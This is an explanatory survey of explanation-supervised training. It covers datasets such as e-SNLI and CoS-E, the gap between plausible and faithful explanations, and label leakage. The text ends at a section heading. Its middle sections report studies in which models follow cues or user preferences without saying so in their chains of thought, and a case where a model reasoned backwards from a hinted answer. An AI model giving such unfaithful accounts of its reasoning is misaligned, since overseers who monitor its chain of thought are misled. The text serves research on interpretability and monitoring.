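# Faithfulness, plausibility and label leakage when models are trained on explanations

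## What is a model given when it is trained on explanations?

Explanation supervision means training a machine-learning model on written explanations as well as correct answers. An ordinary training set pairs each input with a label. An explanation dataset adds text offered as the reason for the label, which researchers interchangeably call an explanation or a rationale. Most of the early work comes from natural language processing. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) counted 65 such datasets in *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of that field's explanation data.

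Training a model on explanations raises two concerns. An explanation can be plausible (convincing to people) without being faithful (reflecting how the model reached its output). It can also help a reader only because it gives away the answer, which is called label leakage. Both problems depend a good deal on what the training data contain and how the model uses them.

### One question about a hamburger

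CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The gold label, which is the answer the dataset counts as correct, is "have fun". For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for these questions in a dataset called Common Sense Explanations (CoS-E). For the hamburger question, an annotator wrote, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

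A model that trains on this item therefore has a question, a list of choices, a gold label and a sentence. Its own answer, the predicted label, can differ from the gold label. If the model picks "indigestion", the annotator's sentence is still a reason for "have fun", so it cannot be the reason the model picked "indigestion". Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that, when the model is wrong, the usual way of scoring explanations rewards those that don't match its answer. Researchers mostly used BLEU, which measures how much wording a text shares with a human reference, so a model that answers wrongly and then explains the gold label will score higher than one that answers wrongly and explains its own answer.

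The annotator's sentence is a free-text explanation, written in the annotator's own words. CoS-E also contains extractive explanations, which are words that annotators highlighted in the question. A highlight is enough for some tasks, such as when a film review is labelled negative and contains "the acting was terrible". For the hamburger question, highlighted words leave out at least one step of the reasoning, which the written sentence supplies, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) show in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) give a clearer example in *WT5?!*. A city government denies protesters a permit "because they feared violence", and the task is to say who "they" are. The reason for choosing the government is that governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, which the text doesn't state.

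### How the two founding datasets came about

The older dataset is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each SNLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one item, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes the adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

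Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label. They highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words plus some others. For entailment, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain. For the other two labels, one good reason was enough. The instructions also asked for explanations that make sense without the original pair, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." A reader can often work out the label from such an explanation alone.

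e-SNLI covers about 569,000 pairs, with one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. Some workers had just inserted the premise and hypothesis into a formula such as "Just because … doesn't mean …". Camburu and colleagues searched for 56 such formulas and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that came close to one. They graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and estimated a final error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where workers tended to give one reason when several were needed. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a later analysis in which Camburu and others found that e-SNLI explanations still largely followed 28 templates, which they considered natural for the task.

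CoS-E is much smaller, and its quality control was looser. Version 1.0 has 8,560 explanations for questions with three choices, and version 1.11 has 10,962 for questions with five. Rajani and colleagues showed each annotator the question, the choices and the gold answer, and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" here was the gold answer, not a model's prediction. Annotators had to highlight at least one word of the question and write at least four words. Only one person explained each question. Rajani and colleagues later removed some formulaic, uninformative explanations. They acknowledged that many of the rest were noisy but judged them good enough to train on.

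That judgement looks too favourable for version 1.11 of CoS-E. Narang and colleagues found a question about what one fills with ink to print, with the answer "printer" and the explanation "health complications". They also asked raters whether 100 human explanations from each dataset supported their labels, with five raters per explanation. By majority vote, the raters accepted 78% of the explanations from e-SNLI and 16% of those from CoS-E. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that one sentence about rivers flowing through valleys is given as the explanation for 529 different items that it does not explain, probably by a single annotator.

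In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined all 1,221 explanations in the development set of CoS-E version 1.11 and judged that 88.45% added no background knowledge that would help anyone understand the answer. One annotator's entire explanation for a question about why a person would like a large house was "This word is most relevant". Wiegreffe and colleagues did not see the same problems in version 1.0, so the interpretation of a CoS-E result depends on which version was used. A later dataset, ECQA, provides new explanations for the version 1.11 questions, including reasons for rejecting the wrong choices.

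In both founding datasets, annotators explained a label they already had. In SNLI, the label came even before the hypothesis. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) describe in *NILE* how workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each of the three labels. Nobody recorded how someone who didn't know the label would have worked it out. Wiegreffe and Marasović add that an annotator may not even agree with the label, in which case the explanation is a guess at somebody else's reasons. They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least checking that the annotator accepts the label.

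A person who knows the answer can still write true and useful reasons for it, as teachers often do. But the data are evidence only of what people say in support of correct answers, and contain no information about the model that will be trained on them.

### Two reasons to train on such data

Hase and colleagues separate two aims. One is to make the model more accurate, on the thought that a sentence about hamburgers and good times carries knowledge that the bare label "have fun" does not. The other is to make the model explain its own decisions, by showing it people explaining theirs. (Wiegreffe and Marasović list a further use, as a reference against which to score the explanations that models write.)

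If the aim is accuracy, an explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer, as long as training on it leads to better answers. One of the two founding papers found such an improvement and the other did not. If the aim is a model that explains itself, its explanation must change when its reasons change, including when the model is wrong. Human explanations of gold labels are a plausible source of knowledge for improving accuracy. For teaching a model to explain itself, they at best demonstrate a style, and researchers can only hope that a model that learns the style will apply it to its own workings.

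### Ways of connecting input, label and explanation

Someone training on these data must first choose whether to use one model or two. In a pipeline, one model writes an explanation and a second, separately trained model predicts the label from it. A self-rationalizing model produces both the label and the explanation. The second choice is whether the model that writes the explanation receives a label. In reasoning mode it receives only the input, and in rationalizing mode it also receives a label. Hase and colleagues built and compared all four combinations, two of which they took from the founding papers.

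| | Reasoning mode | Rationalizing mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Two models in series** | The first model reads the hamburger question and its choices and writes one explanation. The second uses it to pick an answer. | The first model writes an explanation for "have fun", one for "tasty" and one for "indigestion". The second scores each answer together with its explanation. |
| **One model for both tasks** | The model answers the question and, as a separate task, writes an explanation from the question alone. | The model answers the question, then writes an explanation from the question and the answer. |

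Rajani and colleagues' main system belongs in the top left cell. They first trained a language model, GPT, to produce the human explanation when given the question and its choices, followed by the words "commonsense says". They then had it write explanations for every question and passed these to a classifier, BERT, along with the question. Camburu and colleagues built a stricter pipeline for e-SNLI, in which the classifier receives only the explanation.

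The advantage of the strict version is that the label depends on the explanation, because the second model sees nothing else. If the second model also sees the question, it can ignore the explanation. The strict version still doesn't show how the first model arrived at the explanation.

Wiegreffe and colleagues have two objections to strict pipelines for tasks of this kind. First, it is strange to write an explanation before deciding what to explain, because the first model must in effect guess the label without having trained on labels. Second, an explanation written to accompany a question often makes little sense without it. A model that sees only the sentence about hamburgers and good times, plus three choices, is doing a different task from the original one. Camburu and colleagues also acknowledged this second problem, noting that "A woman is a person" can support entailment for one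 pair of sentences and contradiction for another. They still thought the strict design sensible for e-SNLI, because a reader can usually tell which label an explanation in that dataset supports.

The bottom right cell became the common design. Narang and colleagues reduced it to a matter of formatting. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained T5, a model that turns text into text, to produce the label followed by "explanation:" and the reasons. T5 writes from left to right, so each word of the explanation depends on the label already on the page. With $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $e$ for the explanation, the model learns

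$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y).$$

The model gives its answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained such a model and gave it the hamburger question. It answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The answer is right, but the explanation just joins the question and the answer into one sentence. Researchers call this a vacuous explanation.

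Rationalizing mode also brings back the difference between gold and predicted labels. In Camburu and colleagues' version, the explanation writer is given the gold label during training and the classifier's predicted label at test time. When the classifier is wrong, the writer has to justify a wrong answer. Because it was trained on gold labels, its training examples include no justifications of wrong answers and no explanations that expose a mistake.

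### What the training loss rewards

A self-rationalizing model usually learns both tasks at once by minimizing a mixed loss, a single number that adds up its errors on each:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The label loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the gold label, so it shrinks as the probability of "have fun" rises. The explanation loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to each word of the human explanation, given the words before it, so it shrinks as the model gets better at predicting what the annotator wrote.

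In an invented example, a model gives "have fun" a probability of 0.5, so the label loss is about 0.7. If it gives each of the nine words in the annotator's sentence a probability of 0.2, the explanation loss is about 14.5. The explanation loss is much larger because it is summed over words, which is why Camburu and colleagues introduced the weight $\alpha$. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data. With that weight, the mixed loss in the example is about 6.2. Hase and colleagues also tuned for accuracy and chose 0.5. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 produces an ordinary classifier, and setting it to 0 produces a model that only writes explanations.

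Neither term in the loss compares the explanation with the way the model reached its label. A model could pick "have fun" because the phrase often turns up near the word "friends", write the annotator's sentence word for word, and have a very low loss. Wiegreffe and colleagues raise the possibility that a large enough model might learn to label and to imitate explanations equally well without the two skills sharing anything. Narang and colleagues concede that their own system could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Models trained this way may still be faithful, but the loss does not require it.

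### From crowdworkers to chains of thought

Most explanation supervision now comes from language models rather than crowdworkers, in the form of chains of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer. Developers typically have a model work through many problems, use the gold labels to discard attempts that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune the same model or a smaller one on the rest. In the terms used above, the student is a self-rationalizing model in reasoning mode. It learns $p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e)$, so the explanation comes first and can influence the answer, though nothing forces it to. The loss still rewards predicting the next word of a supplied text. Some developers show the writer the correct answer beforehand and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Such an explanation is answer-conditioned, whereas one from a writer who never saw the answer is answer-blind.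 The answer-conditioned writer is in much the same position as the CoS-E annotator, who knew that people eating hamburgers with friends are trying to have fun before explaining why.

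## How can an explanation look right and misdescribe the model?

A sentence about hamburgers and good times can make sense to a reader without showing why a model picked "have fun". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often conflate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model.

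*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. A reader would have no reason to doubt this explanation, because it describes a correct way to add, but it leaves out the lookup.

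### Why people cannot grade faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't measure faithfulness by judging explanations. To check an explanation, they would have to know how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Raters can only report whether an explanation convinces them. For the same reason, nobody can write a set of faithful explanations for a model to learn from. Scoring explanations against gold labels doesn't help either, because it measures how people think the model should have reasoned, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer describes how the model went wrong.

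They also reject judging explanations by whether they help people work with a model, although this test seems more objective. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model relied on.

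The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when someone acts on an explanation because they believe it describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

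Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They don't ask for perfect faithfulness because an explanation approximates the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Critics can therefore keep finding counterexamples to every method.

### What imitation leaves out

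The explanation loss cannot measure faithfulness either, since it compares the model's text only with the annotator's. Two models could give identical outputs, and so have identical losses, even if one picks "have fun" because of the word "friends" and the other because of the word "hamburger". Jacovi and Goldberg found that several tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption would rule out such a pair, but they leave open whether it is valid.

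BLEU, the word-overlap score that Hase and colleagues criticized, is also a poor measure of meaning. If the human explanation is "A woman is a person", a model that writes "A woman is not a person" matches it on five of six words, while one that writes "Females are human" matches it on none. Wiegreffe and colleagues declined to report BLEU because a question can have many valid explanations and because the score correlates poorly with human ratings. A better text-matching score could fix both faults, but it would still only compare the model's text with a person's.

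### Two tests on a self-rationalizing T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues instead looked for signs that the label and the explanation are connected inside the model. They trained the 220-million-parameter base version of T5 as a self-rationalizing model on e-SNLI and on both versions of CoS-E, then devised two tests for such a connection.

The robustness equivalence test checked whether the label and the explanation broke down at the same point as the input was damaged. The researchers added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the vector T5 uses to represent each piece of the input, increased the variance in steps, and counted how many labels changed. They scored the explanations by how much more accurately a second model predicted the gold label when given the explanation as well as the input. If only the labels or only the explanations had broken down, the two could not have been closely connected.

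On CoS-E 1.0, both were stable up to a variance of 15 and became unstable together from 20. At a variance of 10, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Wiegreffe and colleagues reached similar conclusions for e-SNLI and CoS-E 1.11.

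The score for explanations is the weak part of this test. It uses gold labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. Wiegreffe and colleagues used them because the noisy predictions were often too garbled to work with. The score was also low before they added any noise. T5's explanations for CoS-E 1.0 made the second model about 6 points less accurate than it was with no explanation, while human explanations made it about 21 points more accurate.

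The test of feature importance agreement checks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave each input word $i$ an importance

$$a_i = \sum_k \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \ell_k \rVert_1,$$

where $x_i$ is the word's vector and $\ell_k$ is the score that the model gives to the $k$-th word of its output. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} \ell_k$ measures how much a tiny change to the input word would change that score, and the double bars add up the absolute values of its entries. Summing over the words of the label gives the input word's importance for the label. Summing over the words of the explanation gives its importance for the explanation.

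They then masked the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in every item, retrained the model on the masked data, and compared it with a model trained on data with the same share of words masked at random. They first confirmed that masking the words important for the label damaged the label more than random masking did, and that masking the words important for the explanation damaged the explanation more. Then they tested how masking the words important for one output affected the other. Masking the words important for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and masking the words important for the label damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Both results held on all three datasets.

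T5 therefore passed both tests, which Wiegreffe and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. Failing would have counted against the explanations, because an explanation that stays the same when the label's basis disappears can hardly describe that basis. But a model can also pass if it chooses labels and writes explanations separately, as long as both depend on the same input. Take again the model that picks "have fun" because of the nearby word "friends", and suppose it writes about people enjoying meals with friends because annotators write such sentences. Noise that hides the word "friends" ruins both outputs, and masking the word harms both, although the stated reason played no part in the choice. Retraining also measures what a new model can learn without the masked words, which may differ from what the original model used.

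### Explanations that contradict each other

An older test needs no access to the model's internals. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it has reasoned similarly, so its explanations should not conflict. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such conflicts in the strict e-SNLI pipeline, where the second network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

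They started with an explanation the model had written and generated statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by rewriting the explanation in a form typical of another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". They trained a separate network to work backwards from the original premise and a contradictory statement to a new hypothesis. They then gave the premise and the new hypothesis to the original model, and counted a success if it wrote one of the contradictory statements word for word.

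One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the new hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or a success rate of about 4.5%. Because they counted only exact matches, they would have missed contradictions that were worded differently. But they found none in three attempts to spot contradictions by reading the model's output, so a user might not come across one by chance.

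A contradiction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions about the same photograph. It answers that there is an animal because there is a dog, and then that there is no husky because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog the first time and missed it the second, in which case both explanations are faithful and the error is in recognizing the dog. The snowboarding case may be of this kind. The second network received only the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside", so its label did follow from that sentence, even though the sentence is false. It is not known why the first network generated it.

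### Cues that change the answer

A more direct test is to change the model's answer on purpose and see whether its explanation mentions the cause. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), as Barez and colleagues recount. They arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked B for a new question. Their chains of thought gave substantive reasons for B and never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. A forum post called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that these results contradict a simple picture in which the question leads to the chain of thought, which leads to the answer.

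Those models are now old. Researchers have since repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Barez and colleagues report the results of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues put an explicit answer in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually adopted it, though they would often have answered differently without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. (Another paper that cites the study, *Lie to Me* (2026), gives 39% for both.)

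Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the cue "the answer is 4", and could see inside the model how it reached its answer. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, with an intermediate value of 0.8. Internal evidence showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and chosen 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. They posed each question with and without a cue and kept only the cases where the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. For example, a model was asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly chose the Mississippian without a cue, but switched to the Hohokam when told that a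 Stanford professor favoured that answer. A second language model then judged whether the chain of thought mentioned the professor's influence. To count, the text had to indicate that the model would otherwise have answered differently, not just repeat the professor's opinion.

The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the chain of thought passed this test.

| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
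|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one choice, as beside the correct choices in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one choice | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it earlier | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| The user doubts the answer and asks, "Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

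DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same base as R1, acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. The reasoning models did clearly better, but they disclosed some cues far more often than others. A few of the switches may not have been caused by the cue, since models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time through randomness or small changes in wording. Chua and Evans note that their tasks are artificial and that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

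Newer models show the same unevenness in more realistic settings. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models from eight families. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals the user's politics, either in an explicit summary or through emails, messages or browsing history from which the model has to infer them. This information appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model appears to have called. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model took no firm position when the prompt contained no information about the user's views.

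They measured how often the answer followed the user's preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often, in those cases, the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). Together these give the rate of unverbalized adoption, where the model follows the preference without stating any such decision:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR}).$$

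If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when the prompt spelled it out, and less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap in VCR between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models' ability to read the cues does not seem to explain these differences. When Gema and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same material and asked which preference it conveyed, each was right more than 80% of the time.

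Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in unverbalized adoption on seven models and widened it on four, and part of the narrowing occurred because models acknowledged cues in the user's message less often. A second judge model gave higher VCR estimates than the first for every model, but the main findings held, so the ordering of the conditions is more reliable than any single percentage.

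Percentages also depend on whether researchers examine a reasoning model's long thinking trace or the shorter answer it then writes for the user. *Lie to Me* searched for keywords and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue in 95.5% of its traces and 72.5% of its answers. The 95.5% is far above Chen and colleagues' figure, but *Lie to Me* warns that the questions, cues and scoring differed, and a keyword search doesn't check whether the model admits any influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often a trace acknowledged a cue that the answer then left out. The rate was 38.7% for cues that invite sycophancy and 72.2% for those it calls consistency cues, although truncated answers may have inflated the totals.

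A model that acknowledges a cue does not necessarily resist it. In tests of models that read both images and text, *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found that adding a misleading text cue can increase both how often models acknowledge the cue and how often they make the errors it is meant to cause.

### Can an explanation omit the cue and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think researchers have read too much into these results. A model's computation is spread over many components, so a short text has to leave most of it out. An explanation that omits a cue may therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting anything. They also note that a chain of thought can mention a cue that had no influence, for example when the model checks its answer at the end.

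They first repeated the cue test on three small models with three kinds of cue. By that test's standard, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful in every setting. They then ran other tests on the explanations that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and took a changed answer as evidence that the text had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-square cue. In another test, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asked for an answer without a chain of thought. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning one of the steps changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

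They also sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the cue. If $n$ responses follow the cue and $c$ of them mention it, the estimate is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over questions. With the professor cue, gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the other two cues the score barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor cue as a sign that the missing mentions reflect incompleteness. But the score has to rise with $k$ whenever the model mentions the cue at all. A model that mentions it in a random 10% of its responses would reach about 0.81 at $k = 16$. The result shows that gemma can disclose the professor's influence, and tells a reader of any single response very little.

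Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cue into a direct part and a part that passes through the chain of thought. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the chain of thought that the model wrote for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the cue and $c_h$ the chain of thought written in response to that. With $p_h$ for the probability of the answer that the cue suggests,

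$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)],$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

Suppose the probability is 0.1 with neither change, 0.3 when only the cue is present, and 0.5 when only the new chain of thought is present. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.4. With the professor cue, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The change in the answer was therefore partly due to the chains of thought, even though they never mentioned the professor.

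This shows that the text affects the answer, but not that it gives the reader the right reason. In the trigonometry example, the cue shaped the derivation, and the derivation led to 4. Mediation analysis could well find a large indirect effect there, yet someone reading the derivation would believe that the model had calculated 0.8. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements: a faithful chain of thought must contain the information that matters for the answer, it must play a causal role in producing the answer, and there must be no shortcut from the prompt to the answer. An indirect effect establishes the causal role. The direct effects that Zaman and Srivastava also found suggest that there were often shortcuts.

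Part of the disagreement is about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include every critical cause, though not every internal computation, so they would call an explanation unfaithful if it omitted a cue that decided the answer. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete. The omission is equally serious under either name for someone who wants to know what the model would have answered without the professor's opinion. Barez and colleagues concede that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

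Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect whether each text mentioned the cue, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so some of the explanations they counted as omitting the cue may have mentioned it. They repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the cue's words, and their findings held.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) whether a chain of thought that isn't fully faithful can still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for long or complicated work. If so, a model should have trouble hiding its use of a cue when using that cue requires written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven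 models. All of them followed simple cues without saying so, at rates that differed by a factor of about ten. With complex cues, the models' rates of undisclosed following were little higher than the rates at which they gave the same answers with no cue. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, which exceeded that baseline by 17 percentage points.

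## How do explanations give away the label?

In the cue tests, explanations left out something that had decided the answer. Label leakage is almost the reverse problem. The explanation contains the answer, so a reader can recover it without needing any reasons.

### Five routes

The most direct way an explanation can give away the label is to state it word for word. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "The answer is True" as an explanation for a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The question comes from StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning.

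An explanation can also give away the label by paraphrasing it. One CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the choices "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". A model that Hase and colleagues trained generated the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." The word "exhaustion" doesn't appear, so a search for the label would miss the leak, even though the explanation makes the answer obvious.

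A vacuous explanation, like T5's sentence about having fun with hamburgers, gives away the label less directly. For the horse question, it would be "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", which asserts the answer without using the label "True".

The fourth route is a sentence template that annotators use for one class and rarely for others. In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a child in a swing with a woman standing behind, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." A reader could replace all four nouns with nonsense words and still guess the label from "does not imply".

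An explanation can give away the label by elimination only when the reader can see a short list of choices. Reasons like ECQA's for rejecting the wrong choices can then identify the right one without mentioning it. In an invented example for the hamburger question, "Nobody sets out to get indigestion, and 'tasty' describes food, not something people do" leaves only "have fun."

These explanations differ in how much they explain. The sentence about indigestion gives two reasons that a reader can check, and even the template sentence correctly identifies what the premise fails to establish, but "The answer is True" gives no reason.

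### The learner's label and the observer's label

Leakage can affect two kinds of reader. One is a model that learns from explanations, in which case the leaked label is the gold label. A classifier trained on questions paired with human explanations can reduce its loss by finding that label in the explanation. But the new questions it is later given don't come with a human explanation that contains the answer.

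Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5 to predict labels from human explanations without the input, then tested it on explanations from a second T5 that received the input but had never trained on labels. Accuracy fell from 84.84% with human explanations to 53.47% with generated ones on CoS-E 1.0, and from 97.67% to 89.11% on e-SNLI. The drop has more than one cause, since some of the generated explanations would have supported a wrong answer.

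The other reader is an observer who wants to predict a model's output, so the relevant label is the predicted one. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion" and explains that people eat hamburgers to get indigestion. The explanation gives away the predicted label, even though it differs from the gold label. An observer who reads it will predict the output correctly but learn nothing about why the model chose it.

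Leaking the model's output is the same as leaking the gold label only when the model is right. Hase and colleagues count a model's explanation as leaking if an observer can recover the model's output from it. For human explanations, the output is the label the person was explaining, so the leakage rates they report for e-SNLI and CoS-E measure leakage of gold labels.

### How often human explanations leak

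The table shows how accurately T5 predicted the gold label when Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it the input, the human explanation or both. The input-only column is calculated from the gains they report for adding an explanation to the input. For CoS-E, the explanation-only model also received the answer choices, but not the question.

| Dataset | Labels to choose from | Input only | Explanation only | Input and explanation |
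|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 3 | 90.95% | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 3 | 69.16% | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 5 | 61.75% | 68.63% | 80.84% |

On all three datasets, T5 did better with the explanation alone than with the question alone. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of human explanations leak the label in e-SNLI and about 85% in CoS-E. Those figures are close to the first two rows of the explanation-only column, but they also come from a T5 model reading explanations without the input, so the agreement is little evidence of how well a human reader could infer the label.

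Some of these correct answers are luck. If a classifier recovers the label from a share $r$ of explanations and guesses at random among $K$ labels for the rest, its accuracy is $A = r + (1 - r)/K$, which gives

$$r = \frac{A - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

This reduces the figure from 84.84% to about 77% for CoS-E 1.0 and from 68.63% to about 61% for CoS-E 1.11. For e-SNLI, it is still about 97%. The calculation is rough, because a model can often beat random guessing by picking whichever choice sounds most like an answer. Still, a leakage rate of 85% means less on a task with three choices than on one with twenty, because random guesses are right more often when there are fewer choices.

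A low leakage rate isn't a sign of quality either. CoS-E 1.11 has the lowest rate in the table and also the worst explanations. The explanation "health complications" cannot leak the answer "printer" because it has nothing to do with printers. In a similar case from Hase and colleagues, the question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The annotator's whole explanation was "being able to use", one of the wrong choices. A T5 observer and a human observer both classed it as non-leaking, but anyone who trusted it would have picked the wrong answer.

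The rate is much higher for e-SNLI partly because its annotators were told to write explanations that make sense on their own. Wiegreffe and colleagues think this is probably why adding the input raised accuracy by only about 1 point on e-SNLI, but by about 6 and 12 points on the two versions of CoS-E.

### A good argument also gives away its conclusion

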